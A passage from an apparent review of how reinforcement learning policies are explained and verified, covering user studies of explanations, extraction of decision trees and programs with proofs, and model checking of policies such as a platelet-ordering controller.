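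The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a game state with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, which makes 400 answers per method:

- The similar-moment video finds a similar observation from the agent's training and shows what the agent did next.
- The reward forecast uses text and a chart to present the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps.
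- The action description states the agent's next action in words.
- The saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the next action.

All the methods except the saliency map come from earlier work by Towers. After each method, participants rated their confidence, their understanding and how easy it was to identify the goal, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
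|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-moment video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, only one method achieved better than random accuracy for the tested goals. This is true if it means that only the video beat chance on every goal, but the reward forecast also beat chance overall. With the forecast, 13 participants got no goals right, 78 got one or two, and 9 got three or four. The average was 1.4 out of 4, where guessing would give 1. Because the 400 answers come from 100 people, and one person's answers may be right or wrong together, a test should count people instead of answers. Counted this way, the average is about four standard errors or more above guessing, regardless of how many of those nine participants got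 three right and how many got four, so luck is a poor explanation.

Most of the forecast's advantage came from one goal. Participants identified the agent that was trying to die in 50.5 per cent of cases, but averaged only about 30 per cent on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the forecast was enough to identify it, though about half the answers were still wrong. There is little evidence that the forecast helped participants tell the other goals apart.

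Participants who saw the action description also did well on one goal, scoring 46.5 per cent for survival, but a likely cause is their tendency to choose that answer. They chose "survival" in 144 of their 400 answers and "pills and ghosts" in only 59. Someone who always answered "survival" would get every question about that agent right but score only 25 per cent overall. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that agents were trying to survive or eat dots.

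The saliency map misled people more systematically. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, a map could accurately show what influences the network and still lead viewers to the wrong conclusion.

Even with the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3 per cent for pills and ghosts down to 40.5 per cent for dots. Participants who watched the dot-eating agent chose pills and ghosts more often than dots. Only 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four video questions right.

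Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' ratings of ease or understanding and their accuracy. The action description scored almost as high as the video for understanding, although its accuracy was 24 points lower. The reward forecast had the lowest average on all three ratings but the second-best accuracy. Confidence in individual answers tracked accuracy better for the video, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With the action description, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were right. With saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24 per cent of those were right, roughly what guessing would achieve.

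The study used only 20 game states and one trained agent per goal, and analysing the results by participant instead of by answer doesn't remove that limitation. No group saw the game state alone, although the near-chance results for two methods suggest that the states revealed little. Towers and colleagues add that the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly, and that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Clearer instructions might therefore have raised the scores.

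### Judging whether an update helped

When an agent learns from a user's feedback, the user has to decide whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. They recruited 308 people and analysed data from 280. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system proposed replacing its policy with whichever pre-trained policy agreed best with the corrections.

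Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The first group saw the policies on the board where participants had just given feedback, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group got each update automatically instead of choosing, so it provides no evidence about how well people choose without a demonstration.

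The choice of board mattered most when an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly in 72.7 per cent of these cases, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the feedback board again. The second group did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random, even though the researchers had warned all participants that updates could make the agent worse. Participants who saw the feedback board again were better at judging performance on that board alone. They recognised 89.8 per cent of improvements there, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

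Despite this difference in judgment, the two groups' satisfaction scores did not differ significantly, averaging 4.98 for the feedback board and 4.90 for the largest difference. As before, people who saw the feedback board agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

The reported p-values are probably too small, so they overstate the certainty of the main result. Solomon and colleagues report a test statistic of 24,771 for the overall comparison between these two groups, which had 73 and 62 members. If each person counted once, the statistic could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526, so the researchers must have treated rounds from the same person as independent. The gap of 31 points on harmful updates is still large.

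To find the board with the largest difference, the system needs the scoring rule and has to run both policies, so it could also calculate which policy is better and tell the user. The demonstration would be more valuable if the user cared about something missing from the rule, but in this experiment Solomon and colleagues gave participants the same rule that the system used.

### Rated explainability and performance

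At least one study has found a link between ratings and performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, assigned 286 people to eight groups. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about short texts with help from a virtual assistant. One group got suggestions without explanations, and each of the others got suggestions with one kind of explanation. The researchers prepared the explanations themselves, so the study compares forms of explanation and doesn't test any method on an RL policy.

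Participants rated counterfactuals, sentences naming the most relevant feature, and similar past cases as more explainable than probability scores. Higher ratings were associated with higher trust (p < 0.0001) and better performance (p = 0.01). With 286 people, a simple correlation of about 0.15 is enough to give p = 0.01, and a correlation of that size would mean that ratings accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in performance. The explanations did not change how often people followed the assistant. Silva and colleagues state that they looked for relationships and did not investigate causes.

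Trust ratings are even harder to interpret without a comparison group. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) convert neural policies into simpler models and claim that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. In their study, 50 people used a decision tree to work out its action in four Ms. Pacman states, then rated their trust in it. No group saw a different explanation or none, and the paper charts the answers and ratings without stating an overall accuracy. Nobody could have answered the questions from the published tree on which Qian and colleagues say they based them. That tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000.

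### Findings that repeat and findings from one game

The gap between how well people think they understand an agent and how well they actually do has appeared with different explanations and tasks. Towers and colleagues found it when people tried to understand agents' goals in Ms. Pacman, and Solomon and colleagues found it with policy updates on a grid. The explanations in *ACTER* also made people more confident but no better at diagnosing failures. Towers and colleagues see the same pattern of confidence and poor performance in *GANterfactual-RL* and in the study by Septon and colleagues. In the StarCraft experiment by Madumal and colleagues, however, satisfaction and prediction improved together. Ratings and performance can therefore agree, but researchers can't tell whether they do from ratings alone.

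Examples of agents' behaviour helped people judge skill in the HIGHLIGHTS study, identify goals from videos in a second study, and reject harmful updates in a third. The three studies used two environments, Pacman and a grid. Each either found that careful selection of examples made a difference or included it in the method, so they don't show that arbitrary recordings would help. Saliency maps alone produced no significant benefit in two studies, which used different games and computed the maps in different ways. Both studies tested non-experts, and neither rules out that developers could learn to use such maps.

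Other findings have much narrower support. The evidence that reward bars expose hidden faults comes from eight people in the game that Anderson and colleagues built, and the evidence that too much explanation harms prediction comes from three decision points in the same game. The evidence for causal explanations comes mainly from the StarCraft study, since the later experiment in another strategy game had only eight participants.

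Pacman is also overrepresented. It was the setting for the HIGHLIGHTS study, *GANterfactual-RL*, *ReShap*, and the experiments by Septon et al. and Towers et al. Many people already know how a person would play it, and some may have answered from that knowledge instead of from the explanation, as the preference for "survival" suggests. Few people would have such knowledge of a new industrial robot.

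## Replacing a neural policy with a tree or program that can be checked

None of the explanations in those user studies came with a proof. It is hard to prove anything about a neural policy because the network combines thousands of weights or more to compute each action. Some researchers therefore use the network to train a second policy, usually a decision tree or a short program, that people can read and software can check. They call this policy extraction.

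### How VIPER extracts a tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The tests and the actions at the ends of the branches are the tree's nodes, and the end nodes are its leaves. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a tree from a trained network and its $Q$ values. It repeats four steps:

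1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states in proportion to a weight $w(s)$.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree performed best.

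Running the tree during training matters because its mistakes can lead to states the network never visits, and it needs to learn what to do there. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained this way outperformed policies trained only on the network's own runs, both in simple control tasks and simulated robots. Qian and colleagues use only the network's own runs in *ReShap*, which is reasonable for describing the network's usual behaviour but less so for training a replacement.

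The weight of a state is the most that a single wrong action could cost there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the network's policy from $s$ onwards. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, this equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. For the original ledge robot, the values are:

| Distance | Network's action | Q(slow) | Q(fast) | Weight |
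|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | fast | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.001 |
| d = 3 | slow | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| d = 2 | slow | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Suppose the tree is allowed no tests, so it has to take the same action everywhere. In 100 runs, the network visits d = 4 every time, where it goes fast, and d = 2 about 90 times, where it goes slow. The majority of these labels are "fast", but a robot that always goes fast docks in only 10 of 100 runs. With the weights, "fast" has a total weight of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 and "slow" has 90 × 0.9 = 81. The tree therefore goes slow everywhere and docks in 90.9 of 100 runs, compared with 91 for the network.

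A tree with one test can match the network at all three distances:

```
Is d at most 3?
    yes: slow
    no:  fast
```

The data don't fully determine this tree. They include no example of d = 3, so "Is d at most 2?" would fit them equally well. A tree-fitting algorithm that puts the threshold halfway between 2 and 4 gets d = 3 right by luck.

Bastani and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for weighting states by how much return a wrong action loses. The loss from an action $a$ in state $s$ is $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. They prove that the new policy's expected return falls short of the network's by the expected sum of these losses over the states the new policy visits. The always-slow robot loses 0.001 at d = 4 and nothing afterwards. The always-fast robot loses 0.9 at d = 2, which it reaches in 90 per cent of runs, so it loses 0.81 on average and its docking rate falls from 0.91 to 0.10.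 Yet the always-fast robot disagrees with the network less often, 0.9 times per run compared with once for the always-slow robot.

They use this result to bound how far the new policy can fall short of the network. The bound requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so it motivates VIPER but doesn't apply to it. Even so, VIPER achieved a perfect score on the Atari game Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger, an older algorithm that treats all errors as equally serious, needed 7,967.

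### Proving something about a tree

Each leaf of a tree covers the region of states defined by the tests on the path to it. To prove that the ledge tree never chooses "fast" when d ≤ 2, a researcher uses a solver to search for a state with d ≤ 2 that reaches the "fast" leaf. That leaf requires d > 3, so no such state exists, and the property holds in every state, whether or not the robot is loaded. If such a state did exist, the solver would return it as a counterexample. The property covers only the tree's choice of action, and the robot can still slip off the ledge from d = 2.

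Proving a property of whole runs also requires a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle at the bottom has to return it. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the states along straight boundaries, so linear equations can describe each time step, with a different set for each region. They combined these equations across time steps to express the claim that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. If that is true, the same argument applies after every return, and the paddle never misses. They then gave the negation of the claim to Z3, a standard solver, because the claim is proved if its negation has no solution.

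The tree had achieved the maximum score in 50 test games, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test that triggers a safer action or by lengthening the paddle slightly. With either fix, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Every check took about five seconds or less.

Their other proofs are narrower than "verified" might suggest:

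| Task | Tree | Score | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 of 21 | How far five game states can change before the action does |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 of 250 | Never loses, after either fix |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 of 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps in a linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with formulas at the leaves | 200 of 200 | Recovers from small disturbances in a polynomial approximation |
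| Half-cheetah robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 (network: 4,189) | Nothing |

The researchers could not prove that the Atari tree wins, because they had no model of how the game moves from one state to the next. For balancing a pole on a cart, they first extracted a tree from a neural network. Both the tree and the network got perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning that the pole settles back to upright, so the researchers extracted another tree from a classical controller. Trying to prove a property can therefore expose a weakness that the reward doesn't penalise, provided that someone thinks to specify the property.

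Checking the Atari tree took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It analysed a separately trained network, not the one that taught the tree. Kohler and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about interpretability from such timings, because verifying trees and verifying networks require very different software.

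### The proof does not transfer to the network

A proof about an extracted tree does not apply to the network unless the researcher also proves that the two agree wherever the property applies. In toy Pong, Z3 found a fault in the tree that the original network did not have, so extraction had introduced an error. After the repair, Bastani and colleagues had a proof for the tree but none for the network, and they note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

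The opposite case may be more dangerous. Suppose the ledge robot's network had learned to go fast at d = 3. Its runs from d = 4 would look the same, so VIPER could extract the same one-test tree, and a solver would prove that this tree never goes fast at d = 3 or below. But the network would go fast the first time somebody put the robot down at d = 3.

Some claims of verification blur the distinction between the network and the policy extracted from it. *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) divides the state space into small boxes and assigns one action to each. If the actions come from a fixed list, the method samples five states in a box and uses the network's most common action if it appears at least four times. Otherwise, it samples again. The resulting system is then checked against statements in linear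 temporal logic (LTL), a language for claims about what "always" or "eventually" happens. In one example, a car has to climb out of a valley. The paper proves that the car eventually gets past the target position if it starts within a tiny range of states. The check covered about 1.2 million boxes and took 45 minutes.

The extracted policies earned about as much reward as the networks. Jin and colleagues also report that their checking time does not depend on the network's size, and that they verified several systems for which ReachNN*, a tool that analyses the network itself, returned no result. Both advantages come from leaving the network out of the proof. Five samples from a box can't rule out that the network acts differently elsewhere in it, so what is proved about the extracted policy may not hold for the network, which is what ReachNN* tries to verify.

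The simplest solution is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the policy in use, though it still holds only within the model of the environment. But the tree then has to perform the task well on its own.

### Programs, teams and trees without a teacher

A tree of simple tests on the current state is an awkward way to express smooth control or to use past observations. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts short programs instead. A person first writes a sketch, a template that limits the program's form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, standard engineering formulas that set an action from the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. The algorithm searches for a program that fits the sketch and whose actions stay close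 to the network's. Like VIPER, it expands its data with states that the new policy visits.

One resulting program controls acceleration using only 2 of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program targets an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise it targets 0.40. The complete driving policy was 13 per cent slower per lap than the network on one track and 45 per cent slower on a harder one. However, it steered more smoothly than the network and finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on all of them.

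Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed readings have barely changed over the last few steps, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but they acknowledge that this bound is not very useful, since the simulator already limits commands to a set range. The method depends heavily on a person's sketch of the program. Without it, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a race. On a simpler task, *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports finding simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they imitate.

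Teams of agents create a different difficulty, because a good action for one agent may depend on another agent doing its part. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first extend VIPER by extracting a tree for each agent while its teammates keep using their networks. This works poorly when the agents have to coordinate, since a small tree may be unable to take the actions that its teammates' choices depend on. Their second method, MAVIPER, therefore grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what each finished tree will do. It discards training examples for which too few of the trees would choose the right action. The researchers report better coordination in three simulated environments with trees at most six levels deep. They tested the performance of the trees themselves because they intend to deploy them.

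Other methods train a tree without imitating a network. In a comparison by Bastani and colleagues, an early one scored only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs. Newer methods do better. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) optimise the tree directly and argue that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

A tree trained to copy a network also copies the network's complications. Another policy can perform as well, or nearly as well, with a much smaller tree. In the ledge example, a tree needs a test to copy the network exactly, while going slow everywhere needs no test and is only 0.1 percentage points worse. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where some optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the optimal policy that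 a standard model checker computes doesn't fit even in a tree of depth 5.

Their tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree up to a chosen depth in an MDP with known transition probabilities. It starts with a set of candidate trees and calculates the best value that any policy in a larger, easier-to-search set could achieve. If that value is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards all the candidates at once. Otherwise, a solver checks whether one of the candidate trees can represent the better policy. If so, the tool keeps that tree, and if not, it splits the candidates into smaller sets and repeats the process. A completed search proves that no tree up to the chosen depth does better. But in most experiments the search reached its 20-minute limit first, so the result was only the best tree found by then.

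### The price of a smaller policy

In one of dtPaynt's examples, a robot crosses a slippery maze. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4 per cent more. It acts poorly in a staircase-shaped corner, but this adds little to the average because the robot mostly avoids that corner. A robot that starts there will show much more of the bad behaviour.

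Trees for larger problems can also be made much smaller. For a model of a network protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut a tree representing an optimal policy from 236 tests to 22, with a loss of about 1 per cent. On a scale where random action scores 0 and the optimum scores 1, a tree for another protocol scored above 0.93 and was 38 times smaller than the tree that copied an optimal policy. For a large maze, the tree was 25 times smaller but scored only 0.76, and the tool found no tree close to optimal within its depth limit of 8.

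The last small gains in performance can require many more nodes. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 31 nodes to tie with its opponent, 127 to win by 20 points and 769 to win by the full 21. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with nearly 10,000 nodes still performed 4 per cent worse than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares some authors with Kohler and colleagues' study, argues that people can't work through such deep trees, even though software can always list the rules behind an action.

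Simpler policies sometimes perform as well as complex ones, or better. Kohler and colleagues extracted about 40,000 policies from existing networks and found that they almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks. In a version of Pong that supplies the positions of objects instead of pixels, only relatively simple policies solved the game. This may be because a restricted policy can't fit accidental details of its training data. However, the extracted policies performed worse on average than the original networks on simulated robots and Atari games, and none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in each state.

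### Is a smaller policy easier to understand?

Researchers often use the number of nodes in a tree as evidence that people can understand it. Kohler and colleagues object that someone working out a single action follows only one path through the tree. A balanced tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, but reaching any of them takes at most nine tests. A single decision could therefore be easy to follow even if nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

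They propose to measure these two kinds of difficulty separately, without human participants. They measure the effort of working out one action by the time a processor takes to compute it, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the size of its program in bytes. They first "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as plain Python, with every calculation written out and run in sequence. Without this step, optimised library code gives policies of the same type nearly identical scores, however many parameters they have.

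The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and very small neural networks. Ordinary trees ran faster than networks, but some networks were smaller as programs than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task, as a small network did best in a lunar landing game and a tree did best in Pong.

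Kohler and colleagues present these results as validation of their method because the results agree with earlier work on interpretability. Where trees beat networks, they cite user studies of classification models that favoured trees, and where networks won, they cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree. This agreement is weak evidence, because earlier work could be cited for either ranking and almost any result would have seemed to confirm the method. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a stand-in like this should normally have been validated with people first, and nobody has tested this one with people reading policies.

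The amount of computation a policy requires may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for a person to follow. The unfolded linear policy for the valley car computes three scores with formulas such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575 and takes the action with the highest score. A computer does this almost instantly, but most people would need a calculator. They could check at a glance whether a number exceeds a threshold.

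The measures are more convincing as a guide to what software can check. Kohler and colleagues ran 500 random queries per task and found that the time needed to prove a property of a small network rose steeply as its program grew or became slower to run. They used random queries because designing queries that cover every risk is an open problem.

Neither measure reflects whether a reader can understand the features. The first test in Qian and colleagues' tree is short and quick to compute, but it uses one of 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The unreadable part of the policy now describes the state instead of choosing the action.

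A tree can also be small because it leaves out information the reader needs. In a model with a million states, dtPaynt found an optimal tree with no tests, while a tree that copied an optimal policy had about 393,000 tests. The smaller tree contains a single action, and the system acts at random wherever that action is unavailable. To predict what the system will do, a reader has to know which actions are available in each state, which the tree doesn't show.

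## Model checking a trained policy and explaining the result

A proof about an extracted tree doesn't cover the network that the tree imitates. Researchers can avoid this gap by querying the network itself for its action in each state. A model checker then calculates where those actions lead. Because the method only queries the network, it works the same way for a network of any size, but it needs a complete model of the environment.

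### Calculating the ledge robot's risk

The researcher first describes the environment as an MDP, often in PRISM, a language for specifying states, actions and transition probabilities. Starting from the initial state, a program computes the policy's action, adds every state that action could lead to, and records the probabilities. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left to add. The result is the induced Markov chain. For an unloaded ledge robot that starts at d = 4, the chain has only four states: d = 4, d = 2, docked and fallen.

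The researcher also has to state a precise requirement. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a temporal logic for requirements that involve chance. For example,

$$P_{\le 0.1}(\Diamond\,\text{fall})$$

means that the probability of eventually falling is at most 0.1. The diamond stands for "eventually", and a bound such as $\Diamond^{\le 200}$ limits it to the next 200 steps. The "until" operator, $A\ U\ B$, means that A holds at every step until B does. Writing $P_{=?}$ instead of a limit asks for the probability itself.

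To calculate it, the checker uses the fact that the risk in any state is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Let $p_d$ be the robot's probability of eventually falling from distance d. At d = 2, the trained policy goes slow and the robot slides off with probability 0.1, so $p_2 = 0.1$. At d = 4, it goes fast, which leads to d = 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the dock:

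$$p_4 = 0.9 \times p_2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

A robot that always goes slow passes through d = 3 in most runs. Its risk there is $p_3 = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so

$$p_4 = 0.9 \times p_3 + 0.1 \times p_2 = 0.081 + 0.01 = 0.091.$$

The slow policy, which looks cautious, is therefore slightly riskier. Under either policy the robot can fall only from d = 2, and it gets there in 91 per cent of runs under the slow policy, compared with 90 per cent under the trained one. If the probability of falling had to be at most 0.09, only the trained policy would meet the requirement.

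A model checker can also analyse the MDP without a policy to find the lowest and highest risk that any policy could have. For the robot, these are 0.09 and 0.91. The trained policy already has the lowest risk, so retraining can't make it safer, and an owner who wants fewer falls has to change the floor or the robot.

The chain leaves out d = 3, so the answer would still be 0.09 if the network went fast there. If the robot might be put down at d = 3, the researcher has to add it as a starting state. The risk from d = 3 is 0.09 if the network goes slow and 0.1 if it goes fast.

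If a policy chooses its actions at random, the chain has to include every action it might take. Gross and Spieker compared this full chain with a shortcut that follows only the most probable action in each state. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, where a climber has to avoid falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full chain gave 1. The property had no time limit, so even a small recurring chance of a bad move can add up to certainty. The full chain had 40,960 states and took about 22 minutes to check, compared with 8,192 states and two and a half minutes for the shortcut.

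### A blood bank's ordering policy

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this procedure to a neural policy that orders platelets, a blood component that lasts about five days. The COOL-MC tool combines RL with the Storm model checker. The model represents a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Each state includes the day of the week and the number of units in stock at each of five ages. The policy can order up to 30 units on weekdays and none at weekends. Demand is random, with a different average for each day. During training, the penalty for each unit of unmet demand was five times the penalty for each expired unit.

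The full model has 1.68 million states, but the chain for checking stockouts has only 5,209. Within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day), the bank has a 2.9 per cent probability of running out of platelets and a 1.1 per cent probability of filling its store.

The lowest achievable probabilities are about 3 in 10 billion for running out and exactly 0 for filling up. A checker normally calculates each minimum separately, so one policy may not achieve both. For example, a bank that never ordered anything would never fill its store but would be more likely to run out. Even so, almost all of the 2.9 per cent comes from the policy's choices rather than unavoidable swings in demand, although eliminating some of it might cause more units to expire.

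Both percentages also depend on what "empty" and "full" mean in the model. Gross's model meets the day's demand and delivers the pending order in a single step. If demand exceeds stock on a day when an order is pending, the next state already contains the new units and doesn't count as empty. The probability that some patient goes without platelets could therefore be higher than 2.9 per cent. Gross treats a full store as a sign of potential waste, but units can also expire in a half-empty store, so the probability of a full store doesn't measure waste directly.

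A further query gives the probability that stock stays at five units or more until the bank runs out. It is 0.015, about half of the total probability of a stockout. In these runs, stock falls from at least five units to none in one step. Gross concludes that the other half of stockouts follow a gradual decline, which gives staff time to act. That doesn't follow from the formula, because the other half includes every stockout run in which stock fell below five at any earlier time, even if it recovered for weeks before the stockout.

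### From a verdict to an explanation

When a policy fails a requirement, the most direct explanation is a counterexample, a set of paths through the chain whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Suppose the ledge robot's owners allow a fall risk of 0.05. Under the trained policy, the path from d = 4 to d = 2 and over the ledge has probability 0.09, so this path alone shows that the policy fails. If the owners allow a risk of 0.09, the always-slow policy fails, but showing this takes two paths. The path through d = 3 and d = 2 has probability 0.081, and the path that slides straight from d = 4 to d = 2 has probability 0.01, for a total of 0.091.

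These paths are as certain as the verdict because both come from the same chain. But in a large chain, a counterexample may need so many paths that nobody can see what they have in common.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, extract only the states and actions that can lead directly to a violation. For each one, they ask a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, what went wrong and which action would have been better. They then put the suggested actions into the policy and check it again. For a simulated cleaning robot, the suggested actions reduced the probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406, while using the policy's second choice of action instead increased it from 0.603 to 0.660.

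The second check proves that the new actions are safer in the model, but not that the language model's explanations are correct. Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 of the explanations themselves and judged about three-quarters correct, though they acknowledge that such judgments may be subjective. The last step may also be the wrong place to look for a mistake. For the ledge robot, the method would extract "slow at d = 2", but the only alternative there is a certain fall.

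Gross explains the platelet policy by altering it or adding labels to the chain's states, then running the model checker again. Each new probability is proved for the altered or labelled chain, but the reason Gross infers from it is a hypothesis about the original policy, and sometimes another reason fits equally well.

One such alteration is feature pruning, which sets to zero all the weights that connect an input feature to the rest of the network. Pruning the number of freshest units raises the policy's stockout probability by 1,048 per cent, to about 33 per cent, and pruning the number of next-freshest units raises it by 883 per cent, to about 29 per cent. Pruning the number of oldest units raises the probability of a full store the most, but only from 1.05 to about 1.4 per cent. Gross concludes that the policy relies on information about fresh stock to avoid shortages and mainly on information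 about older stock to avoid a surplus.

However, pruning a feature has the same effect as fixing its value at zero, and the network may have had little training on such inputs. Suppose a researcher prunes distance, the only feature that affects the ledge robot's actions. The network would choose the same action at every distance. If that action is "slow", the risk of a fall rises from 0.09 to 0.091, and distance looks almost irrelevant. If it is "fast", the risk rises to 0.9. Both checks would be correct, but the apparent importance of distance would depend on which action the network chooses when the input is zero.

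Pruning the platelet policy's information about pending orders changes neither probability. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to infer enough from the stock. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has always arrived by the time the policy chooses the next one, so this feature adds no information.

COOL-MC can also label each state with its most important feature. It shuffles one feature's values among the states, measures how often the policy's action changes, and repeats this for the other features. PCTL formulas can then refer to the labels, so a researcher could calculate, for instance, the probability of reaching a Friday on which the day of the week is not the most important feature. This might be a concern because the bank can't order again until Monday. In Gross's results, the oldest stock is most important in the initial state, and the middle age group first becomes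 most important after about 21 steps on average. The checker calculates these times exactly from the labels, but the labels depend on random shuffling, which can combine values that never occur together.

Labels for actions are more reliable because they record what the policy does. They show that the policy never chooses some order sizes and would take about 400 million steps on average to choose one other size for the first time.

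Gross also tests what would happen if the policy ordered 6 units whenever it would have ordered 14, which it does in 11.8 per cent of reachable states. The probability of a stockout changes from 0.029 to 0.0287, and that of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when the bank has plenty in stock. But the chain might rarely visit those states, or the policy might order more the next day to make up the difference. Querying the probability of ever ordering 14 units when stock is below five could help decide between these explanations.

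Two methods can also give different impressions of the same policy. In *COOL-MC*, a separate paper on bridge maintenance, Gross (2026) checks a policy that shares a repair budget among three bridges over 20 years. In the model, whose deterioration rates are largely invented, the probability that a bridge fails is 3.5 per cent under this policy, while the lowest achievable is 0. A saliency measure indicates that the condition of bridge 1 affects the network's output more than that of either other bridge. Yet reducing the ten-point rating for bridge 1 to three levels barely changes the failure probability, from 3.547 to 3.542 per cent. The results are compatible, because an input can strongly affect a network's output without its precise value mattering for safety.

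In another, more revealing test of the bridge policy, Gross alters the year the policy observes so that the plan always appears to be in its last four years. The failure probability rises to 7.5 per cent. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to cut maintenance near the end, when a failure has little time to reduce its reward. This explanation has better support than most because the test changes only one input and the reward gives a clear reason for the behaviour.

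In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker combine model checking with statistics about the policy network's neurons. They use a model checker to find the reachable states relevant to a safety property, then measure which neurons tend to be active together in those states. The set of states is exact for the model, but the correlations don't establish which neurons cause the policy to act safely.

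### One decision or a whole run

All these checks follow a policy over time, while other tools examine a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses this distinction to organise the field. A one-step check tests whether any input in a given set makes the network produce an output from a set defined as unsafe. For example, it might test whether a robot with an obstacle directly ahead could ever choose "forward", given a certain amount of sensor noise. This requires no model of how the environment changes.

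Researchers compressed the policy of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, into neural networks that are a well-known benchmark for one-step checks. A proof about such a network can establish that it gives the right advice for a whole range of inputs, but not that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move afterwards.

But the calculation for the ledge robot assumed that its sensor was always right. Suppose that at d = 2 the sensor can give any reading $r$ from 1.6 to 2.4. The network scores each action and picks the higher-scoring one. To be safe, it must score "fast" below "slow" for every possible reading.

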